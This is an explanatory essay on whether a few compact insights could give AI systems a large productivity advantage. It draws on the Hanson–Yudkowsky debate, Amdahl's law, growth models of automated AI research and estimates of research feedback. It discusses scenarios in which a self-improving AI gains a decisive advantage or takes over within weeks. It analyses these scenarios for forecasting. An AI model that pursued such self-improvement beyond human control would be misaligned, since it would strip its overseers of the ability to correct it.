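# Could a few compact cognitive innovations give a general AI system a large productivity advantage over humans?

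## The question and the two main views

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what produces it. Some think it depends on a small number of powerful ideas about how to learn and think, a few of which nobody has found yet. Others think it consists of many specialised methods and a lot of accumulated knowledge, and that it improves piece by piece. If a handful of missing ideas separates present systems from far better ones, whoever finds them could build a system that produces much more than humans do in the same time or for the same money. Otherwise, AI systems could still overtake people, but through a long series of modest gains.

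Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from an argument between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. They argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of the 2011 event. At that event, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid climb in the abilities of AI that improves itself) would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had controlled of theirs. Hanson argued against this. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

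In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his account of their debate, Hanson (2011) reduced the dispute to one question: "how chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking? He then described a scenario in which many very large insights exist, but each works only in a mind built around it, so ordinary humans cannot use it. A team finds one and builds an AI system on it. That system may search for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, find another, restructure itself, and repeat this until it thinks far better than anyone. At that point it still knows almost nothing, but it learns so well that within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this quite unlikely, but he told the audience he was glad that somebody was working on the possibility.

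### Terms

A *productivity advantage* is how much more useful work a system does than humans do with the same time or money. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that uses a similar measure. In it, an AI system becomes "smarter" when it gets better at a wide range of mental tasks "given fixed resources". By this measure, a system that does ten times the work on ten times as many chips has not become smarter.

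A *compact cognitive innovation* is a new method of thinking or learning that can be stated briefly and improves performance on many kinds of task. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a similar concept, which he called an insight. This is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He contrasted it with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers, but never arrive at addition in general because their accumulated special cases already cover nearly everything they meet.

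The *architecture* of a mind or program is the general design it uses to learn and think, and its *content* is the specific knowledge and skills it holds. Hanson illustrated the difference to the Jane Street audience with the example of a city. An engineer could list New York's badly placed roads and subways and plan a better city in the desert. Few people would move there, because a city's success depends mostly on the number of people in it and the many specific things they do.

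The line between architecture and content is not sharp. Yudkowsky counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for cause and effect in one's surroundings. Hanson said during the debate that he would call most improvements to a mind content where Yudkowsky might call them architecture, but that an architecture of a million little pieces is more or less content anyway. So they disagree more about the number of pieces than about the label.

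*Lumpiness* is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson earlier used "chunky" to mean much the same thing, but had switched to "lumpy" by his September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

### How present AI systems learn

The argument began before neural networks took over the field of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a *neural network* as a program that consists of layers of many simple processing units loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and the weights determine how the network turns an input into an output.

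During *training*, developers run the network on examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. Training a large general system has two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns broad patterns from an enormous amount of data, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developers refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers.

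*Compute* is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a network. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. Most leading ones use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most important parts of the input. In the terms above, the transformer and the training algorithm belong to the architecture, and what the weights hold after training is content.

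### The few-insights view

A compact statement of the few-insights view appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), the notes of a meeting at which staff of that grant-making foundation asked Hanson why he doubted it. The summary is Hanson's own, and it has three steps:

1. The human brain achieves its intelligence with a relatively small number of algorithms or large-scale design features.
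2. A single new insight into that structure could therefore improve AI performance a great deal, and the improved AI would help people find the next insight sooner.
3. It might take only a small number of such insights to match or surpass humans in many domains.

Some people who accept all three steps also predict a "hard takeoff", in which one AI system gains abilities within days or weeks and ends up with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

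In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that people would need about ten more insights to build a mind as good as the brain, each the size of the insight into causality in a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He reached this figure by looking through an encyclopaedia of the cognitive sciences to see what was and was not yet understood. He said the number was certainly not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. He called this one of his more intuitive and less easily quantified judgements, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it. Later that evening Hanson said that a takeover by one AI would require a lot of powerful architectural discoveries, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two seemed enough to him. This is compatible with his estimate of ten, because the second figure is his guess at how many architectural advantages such a mind would need to outrun everyone else once it had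 been built.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Human researchers cannot rebuild their own brains using what they discover about thinking, but a program can in principle change its own design and use the new design to look for the next change. Yudkowsky expected a watershed when AI systems could do AI theory themselves. He expected them to acquire content quickly after that, because he thought that a well-designed mind needs less data and calculation than a human to learn the same thing, and that much of human knowledge is already on the internet in a form such a mind could absorb.

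*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him describing the resulting jump as a matter of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But in December 2008 he wrote that a jump lasting two years would support his argument just as well, and he allowed for some years of ordinary progress before it began.

Yudkowsky had argued that evolution put the brain together haphazardly and that human thinking has many visible flaws. At the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson accepted that substantial architectural improvements probably remain, but objected that this does not show that architecture contributes more than content, or that anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the flaws is itself a way to surpass human ability. He wrote that scientists spend so little of their effort on the key insights, and so much on red herrings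 and bad ideas, that the thinking part of science could run at least a thousand times faster. Hanson was not persuaded, and replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

### The toolkit view

Hanson told Open Philanthropy that the brain appears to have many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. In his view, the more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. When Yudkowsky pointed at his own head in 2011 and referred to the algorithm inside it, Hanson replied that it contained millions of algorithms, and that computers were acquiring them a few at a time.

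Hanson likes to compare intelligence to an economy. An innovation can let a firm dominate its industry, as better software did for Google, but the firm remains small beside the world economy because the innovation is of little use to a steelworks or a farm. He thinks intelligence is divided up in a similar way. He adds that large systems with many parts, such as organisms, ecosystems, economies and software, typically improve through small changes to many details. He takes the record of ordinary software over the past half-century as the best guide to how much a single AI insight will achieve, unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

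The toolkit view allows for big ideas. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that a few large advances occur in most fields, but that they usually need many small complementary insights before they work, which spreads their effect over time. The view also allows for machines far more capable than people. Hanson wrote in 2011 that superintelligent systems will exist, and that their abilities will come mainly from vast content and computing power, with general architecture as a minor addition. He also said that his view would shift if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system's performance, and in particular signs of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

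### The reasons each side gave

*Debating Yudkowsky* lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that very powerful insights remain undiscovered. His opponent worded them, but several of the reasons also appear in the transcript.

- Human mental abilities have a strong common factor: people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others.
- People make many specific, well-documented mistakes in reasoning.
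- Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees, their close relatives.
- Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.
- People invented science, a general method, and progress followed in many different fields.
- Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architectures and share little content with one another.

Hanson set five reasons of his own against these.

- Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small innovations. Widely useful ones are rarer and need many supporting ones, and "intelligence" covers an extremely wide range of tasks.
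- Whatever first set humans apart did not at once let them support a larger population. It raised the rate at which that capacity grew, and so did farming and industry, which suggests that the gain lay in spreading innovations better.
- Older AI researchers report that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
- Doug Lenat wrote Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired for its design, and concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of content.
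- Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, its quiz-playing program.

By *The Age of Em*, Hanson's list had grown to fifteen reasons. The last three of the original five describe AI in 2011, and the field has changed a good deal since. Most of Yudkowsky's reasons concern minds, including how human abilities relate to one another, where they fail, and how they compare with an ape's. Hanson's concern the history of invention, growth and research. A reader could accept many of the reasons on both lists without contradiction, which suggests that the two men were partly answering different questions.

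### A position in between, and three separate questions

Based on conversations with AI researchers, Open Philanthropy's staff saw some possibility in 2016 that a few more advances, each about as significant as the recent ones in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), would solve most of the remaining problems in building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in crucial ways. They found it more plausible that a small number of insights would let an AI system learn very quickly how to improve itself in many areas than that the insights would directly raise its performance everywhere. The finished system might be quite complicated, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms.

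Yudkowsky had offered an example of this in the 2011 debate, for a different purpose. He said that natural selection is a single, simple algorithm that produced the human brain, but a poor one because it needed so much time. A simple algorithm can therefore produce a complex result, but its simplicity doesn't show how fast it works.

The intermediate position shows that "is intelligence simple?" contains at least three questions:

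1. Is the learning method simple? Can one state briefly how the system acquires its abilities?
2. Is the resulting mind simple? Once the system has learned, do a few general mechanisms do most of its work, or a great many specialised ones?
3. Are the remaining improvements few and large?

These questions can have different answers. A neural network's training algorithm may fit on a page while its weights hold something as miscellaneous as Hanson thinks the brain is. Researchers may already have the simple learning method, in which case only refinements remain and the next discovery would bring little advantage. A complicated mind may have one weak component that holds back all the others, so that fixing it alone would bring a large gain.

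Hanson and Yudkowsky often moved from one of these questions to another without saying so. Hanson's claim about modules concerns the resulting mind, while his studies of innovation concern the remaining improvements. Yudkowsky's remark about natural selection concerns the learning method, and his estimate of ten insights concerns what people have yet to discover. Whether a new compact innovation would bring a large productivity advantage depends most directly on the size of the remaining improvements. Evidence that a learning method is simple, or that a trained system is complicated, is relevant only with a further argument connecting it to the size of those improvements.

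### Advantages that every developer has

Hanson left one class of gains out of his question. Silicon chips run faster than neurons, and programmers can edit code in ways that nobody can edit a brain. He wrote that these advantages do not count as architectural insights because every competing AI team has access to them. In the debate he added that people can copy machines but not skilled workers.

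Yudkowsky held up a laptop that ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with roughly two hundred for the brain, and asked the audience to imagine a program that did what a brain does a million times faster. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have such machines in their basements, so a team would need something the others lack to beat them all.

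The exclusion is sensible when comparing developers, but comparing AI with humans requires more care. A system that thinks no better than a capable person but runs much faster and in thousands of copies may well have a large productivity advantage over people without any new idea about thinking. Estimating how much an insight contributes to an AI system's output therefore requires first subtracting the share that comes from speed, copying and cheap hardware.

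Hanson did concede one way that a single team might pull ahead without any insight into thinking, which was to scan a human brain and run a computer model of it. The model would be useless until it was fully correct, at which point it could do whatever the person could. If computing was already cheap when a team first got the model right, that team could run a great many copies at once. He thought this timing relatively unlikely.

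### What each view leads one to expect

The views also differ on how far ahead one developer could get. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that for most of history, innovators have gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because others copied them or traded with them. He expects the same with AI, and notes that a decisive lead would require a system that needs nobody else's cooperation in any domain. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a small project that combines published research with a few private insights and shares nothing until it has finished. He said AI projects behave more like species, whose members exchange genes only with each other, than like trading nations.

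A later round of the dispute centred on how much warning the world would get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, recounts it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over the gradualist side from Hanson, expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years. He reasons that a slightly worse but still useful version of any powerful technology usually comes first. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew by discovering "the secret sauce", not by enlarging an earlier one that had failed.

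If Christiano is right, people would see the change coming and could test weaker systems first, but no single actor would control it. If Yudkowsky is right, there would be little warning, and the first developer would hold most of the power. However, even steady progress can surprise everyone if nobody knows at the time which measure shows it to be steady, and if its practical effects appear only near the end.

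In the table, the first two entries for the intermediate position come from Open Philanthropy's notes, and the other three are inferences from them.

| | Few-insights view | Intermediate position | Toolkit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of advances | A few very large ones account for most progress | A few large ones in learning methods, then a mass of learned detail | Many small ones; a rare large one needs many small ones to take effect |
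| Transfer across tasks | One advance raises performance on most mental tasks | An advance speeds up learning, and performance follows area by area | An advance helps mainly in its own area |
| Need for human knowledge | Modest at first; the system learns from little data and absorbs the rest from existing records | Large, but the system acquires much of it by itself | Large; machines must inherit most of what people already know |
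| One developer's lead | Possibly decisive, if the insight stays secret long enough | Lasts until rivals copy the learning method | Significant but not decisive, since rivals copy or trade |
| Warning time | Short; the jump takes hours or weeks, perhaps two years | Depends on how fast the system learns | Long; concrete problems show up in weaker systems first |

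## What theory says about how one improvement can raise overall performance

### Whether a general method can be short

A fully general method of learning can fit into one line of mathematics. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, set out the first one in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). His method, *Solomonoff induction*, predicts the next digit in a string of past observations coded as zeros and ones. It takes every computer program whose output begins with the observed string, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), and combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. After 010101, most of the weight therefore goes to short programs that keep alternating, rather than to longer ones that print 010101 and then something else.

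Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method learns any pattern a computer could generate. If a program of K bits gives the true probabilities behind the data, the squared gaps between the method's forecasts and those probabilities are expected to total at most about 0.35 × K, however long the string runs. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 350 over an unlimited number of forecasts, so the forecasts must eventually come very close to the true probabilities.

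In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His *AIXI* is a hypothetical agent that applies Solomonoff's weights to every program that could describe its surroundings, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. The same definition covers chess, chemistry and conversation, without special rules for any of them.

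No computer can run either method. Finding the programs that print a given string requires knowing which programs eventually print it, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits, allows each one t steps, and needs roughly t × 2^l steps per decision. At l = 1,000, 2^l has 302 digits.

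The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible with unlimited data but can matter a great deal with only a lifetime's worth. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of language can keep AIXI on a poor course of action because it never explores enough to learn better. So a short definition may still depend on the choice of language to supply a good deal of knowledge about the world.

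These results support the few-insights view on one point, that general intelligence would not need a collection of special methods if computation were unlimited. But real machines have limited computation, and the special methods may be what makes general thinking feasible.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to imply that no single improvement can raise overall performance. David Wolpert proved them for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for search problems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). According to the theorems, all methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. For example, suppose a forecaster sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and predicts the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one of the eight possible strings continues with 0 and another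 with 1, so every forecasting rule is right on exactly four of the eight.

Almost all the problems in that average have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The physical world, languages and markets are far more regular than that, so a method that assumes some regularity can beat others at nearly everything people want done. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is one such assumption. The theorems do establish that every learner relies on some assumption about its world. They don't settle whether one compact assumption is enough or whether a useful learner needs thousands of specific ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about something close to this question.

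### How much one improvement helps

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave an argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer. It applies to any improvement that speeds up part of a job. Let the whole job take one unit of time, let s be the share of that time spent on the affected part, and let k be the factor by which that part gets faster. The rest still takes 1 − s and the improved part now takes s/k, so the overall gain is

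gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The table gives the result for a tenfold speed-up and for an unlimited one.

| Share of the work affected (s) | Gain if that part becomes 10 times faster | Gain if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | unlimited |

The same tenfold improvement adds about 1% to output at s = 1%, roughly doubles output at s = 60%, and multiplies it by ten only at s = 100%. Making the improvement stronger hardly helps when s is small. Repeating it on the same part also helps less each time. In the 60% case, the improved part takes up only 13% of the time that remains after the first speed-up, so a second tenfold speed-up adds another 13% to output.

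Much of the argument between the two sides is about s. Hanson's picture of a mind with many modules implies that any one idea has a small s, just as Google's better software was of little use to a steelworks. Yudkowsky's picture implies an s near 100%, because a better way of thinking would improve every task. The two could agree on how much an idea helps within its own area and still disagree a hundredfold about its effect on overall performance.

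An improvement in learning complicates this, because s depends on which work one counts. A method that makes all of a system's training ten times faster lets a developer build a better system for the same money, but it does not make an existing system any faster at tasks such as writing a report. This fits the intermediate position, in which an advance first speeds up learning and performance then improves area by area.

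Amdahl's formula also applies only if the old method could complete every step, even if slowly. If nobody could do one necessary step, a method for that step may allow some output where there was none, and no finite k describes that change. A single missing ability could therefore matter far more than its share of the working time suggests.

The economist Benjamin Jones developed a more flexible version of the same idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He modelled research as a range of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the tasks depend on one another. If research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, the slowest tasks hold back the rest and the model reduces to Amdahl's formula, where s is the share of tasks that machines do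 and k is their cost advantage over people.

When tasks depend less strictly on one another, a research team can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of a cheap one. With a tenfold cost advantage on 60% of tasks, as before, the gain is about 2.9 instead of 2.2 if Jones's bottleneck parameter has a moderate value (θ = −1), and its upper limit is 6.25 instead of 2.5. At θ = 0, the gain is about 4 and has no upper limit. The gain depends a good deal on this parameter, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

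Jones also derived a rule for small improvements. If machines account for 20% of a project's research spending, a 1% improvement in all of them speeds up progress by 0.2%. The effect shrinks as machines get better at the same tasks and grows as they take on new ones. A cognitive innovation is therefore more valuable if it lets machines do new kinds of work than if it makes them much better at work they already do.

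AI research is most likely to run short of compute for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard economists' formula in which thinking and compute can only partly replace each other. At one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Critics of the formula reply that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by several factors of ten without a shortage of either halting progress, which suggests a weaker bottleneck. Even a 30-fold limit would allow a very large productivity advantage, since thirty years of progress could happen in one.

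### Whether gains compound

Amdahl's law treats an improvement as a single event, but an AI system that does AI research could use each improvement to find the next. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. More computing power, faster computers or better algorithms produce more thinking, which can be used to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. The returns are the improvement gained from each round. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve relating investment to returns and say which curves historical evidence had already ruled out.

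Economists have since written such curves down, mostly by adapting a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI it takes this form:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here S is *software efficiency*, which doubles when a developer needs half as much compute for the same performance. R is research input, the total amount of effective research work, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves a given research team's pace of progress.

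Progress stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as S^β, so each doubling of research input, R, supports λ/β doublings of software efficiency, S. The ratio λ/β is the *research feedback*, r.

If AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and the same time if r equals 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless something else, such as new chips, also adds to research input.

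Feedback still increases the total gain when r is below 1. Suppose an innovation permanently doubles efficiency and leaves all other improvements as hard to find as before. The innovation also doubles research input, which in time produces another r doublings, and those produce r² more, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r) doublings. That is two doublings (a fourfold gain) at r = 0.5 and about 3.3 doublings (roughly tenfold) at r = 0.7.

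The condition about other improvements matters because an innovation that merely brings forward what researchers would have found next uses up one of the easier remaining ideas. With r below 1, the model then predicts that the relative advantage shrinks over time, because everyone else reaches the same point and progress beyond it is slow.

Replacing human researchers with AI would also raise research input by a large one-off amount. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. Developers now employ thousands of researchers, and going from 2,000 to two million is about ten doublings. In the simple model at r = 0.5, this would eventually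 raise efficiency by ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, with five doublings coming directly and five through feedback. An r below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large total gain, if compute and data do not run short first.

Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date whenever r stays above 1. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubted that anyone in the field expects this, and showed that the equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, since someone has to train the new system and put it to work. However large each improvement is, efficiency cannot become infinite on a definite date unless that time shrinks towards zero. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*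 (2026) likewise treats the delay as separate from both the research gain that a better system brings and the growing difficulty of improving it further.

Ord also pointed out that most versions of this model describe a growing number of AI workers, each no more intelligent than before. He regards the result as something like a lower limit, since developers could also spend research effort on making the workers smarter. But nobody yet knows how to convert greater intelligence into a number of researchers. This is a serious gap here, because the equation has no term for the possibility that a compact cognitive innovation might allow work that no number of ordinary researchers could do.

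### Current estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers associated with Epoch AI and METR, organisations that study trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares the number of published papers, used as a measure of research input, with gains in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

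Chan and colleagues used the average of these estimates to calculate that, after full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short.

One of its inputs, the average λ of 1.40, is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Economists normally take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. The value is probably high because compute was growing quickly over the same years, and the estimates count gains that came partly from the additional chips as the work of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias, and note that some innovations help only at large scale.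 They also list reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and one exceptional researcher may achieve what many mediocre ones cannot.

In a second method, which does not rely on counting papers, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, weighted by their estimated shares of research spending. This gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. They then asked what would happen if AI supplied unlimited labour while compute for experiments stayed fixed. Because compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input in their estimate, the effective r falls to a third of its earlier value, and the estimates based on counting papers fall to about 0.4 to 0.6. Feedback would then turn one lasting doubling into between 1.7 and 2.7 doublings,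 which is a useful gain but not an explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether acceleration could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself once each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the present figure from engineers' own reports that AI had made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this comes to 9% a point. Multiplying out their figures gives a feedback strength of about 0.56 on the same scale as r. They think the engineers probably overstated the gain, but also that the feedback is getting stronger.

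Even if r starts above 1, it must fall eventually, because software cannot become more efficient without limit. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, put the initial value at about 1.7 and guessed that software could become about ten billion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. If r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain and reaches zero at those limits, it would drop below 1, ending the acceleration, once software was about ten thousand times more efficient. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an episode would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

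Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The uncertainty in every one of these estimates is larger than the estimate's distance from 1, so they give no good reason to be confident in either outcome. They suggest that compute matters more to the outcome than the quality of any one idea, since holding compute fixed is enough to move the central estimates from one side of 1 to the other.

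### Compounding and the size of insights

The growth equation does not include the size of individual discoveries, so seventy improvements of 1%, which multiply to a doubling, have the same effect as one improvement of 100%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People did nearly all of that work, so the gains accumulated without feedback. If the faster model had also been doing the research, each improvement would have helped to find the next.

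A toolkit view of intelligence is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Even if Hanson is right that progress comes from many small improvements, AI progress could still accelerate sharply if AI systems made those improvements themselves.

One developer could also gain a large lead this way without any secret insight. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader is about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower. If progress becomes ten times faster, efficiency doubles more than six times in those three months, and the leader is about 100 times as efficient, as long as the follower cannot copy the leader's work.

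Conversely, the gains from a brilliant idea compound only to the extent that the idea helps with AI research. A method that made AI a thousand times better at predicting the weather would be a huge advance for forecasters, but it would not help anyone find the next improvement in AI.

Even within AI research, feedback may stop producing growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that relies on two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If both initially use the same amount of compute, making that one ten times more efficient improves the whole system by a factor of 1.8, and further progress on it can't raise the total gain above a factor of 2, as Amdahl's law implies. Some methods also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. In either case, the model predicts a burst of growth that stalls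 until AI starts to improve the remaining part.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to optimise AI algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities alone, because a computer can quickly check whether a change made training faster, whereas judgement about a vague business problem is much harder to test. AI systems would then improve rapidly on the tests developers use in research, while their usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace. But work on narrow abilities might also lead to a general advance, such as a way for a deployed model to keep learning from very few examples. In that case, a long series of small gains would have produced the kind of insight that Yudkowsky expected to come first.

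### The objection that ideas get harder to find

Philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on growth assumptions that nobody has properly supported. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014 only by enormously increasing their research effort, because each unit of effort achieved one-eighteenth as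 much at the end of that period as at the beginning.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that growth will continue just because it has been rapid. A well-known 1960 model fitted past world population growth well, but it predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An intelligence explosion would require rapid growth to continue while intelligence rises by several factors of ten, and he thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence.

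The growth model already accounts for Thorstad's main point, that ideas get harder to find. This happens in the model whenever β is above zero, and every estimate of r takes it into account. Chan and colleagues similarly reply that what matters is whether research input grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The industries Thorstad lists had to bring in extra researchers from outside, because a product such as a better drug cannot do research. In automated AI research, the improved AI systems would do the additional research themselves.

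His chip example illustrates the difference. From 1971 to 2014, output doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of output, so r was roughly 5. Although ideas in that industry became much harder to find, the returns were still far above the level at which feedback would have accelerated progress if chips could have designed their successors unaided. However, the figure overstates the returns to research labour, because the effort included spending on equipment as well as people, and software-driven feedback would have to work with a nearly fixed stock of chips.

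This reply shows that diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, but it does not supply the evidence Thorstad asks for, that r will stay above 1 while AI improves by several more factors of ten. The current estimates cover a short period in which people did most of the research and compute grew several-fold each year. An intelligence explosion would happen under very different conditions, with a workforce growing far faster than any economists have studied.

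## Evidence from human evolution and the human mind

Humans do science, build machines and keep improving both. Chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, do none of this, although the two lines separated fairly recently in evolutionary terms. Both sides of the dispute therefore use human evolution and the structure of the human mind as evidence about how much a small change in design can achieve.

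### The human–chimpanzee argument

The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly six million years ago, which is about 1% of the time since the first animals. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while humans have settled every continent and visited the Moon. Yudkowsky took this contrast as a sign that a few powerful features of brain design account for the difference. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) describes the general argument that because a small evolutionary step brought an enormous gain in success, a small step in AI research might do the same.

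The biological change looks modest. Where human and chimpanzee DNA lines up, about 1.2% of the single letters differ. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to one change in growth: the brain keeps growing at its fast foetal rate into early infancy because a few regulating genes act differently. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may help explain the brain's size by prolonging growth before birth.

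The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, made the comparison more exact. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counts the neurons in samples. She found that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent's brain 35 times larger but a primate's only 11 times larger, because primate neurons stay about the same size. At these rates, a 1.5 kg brain should hold about 93 billion neurons in a primate and 12 billion in a rodent. The average human brain weighs that much and holds 86 billion.

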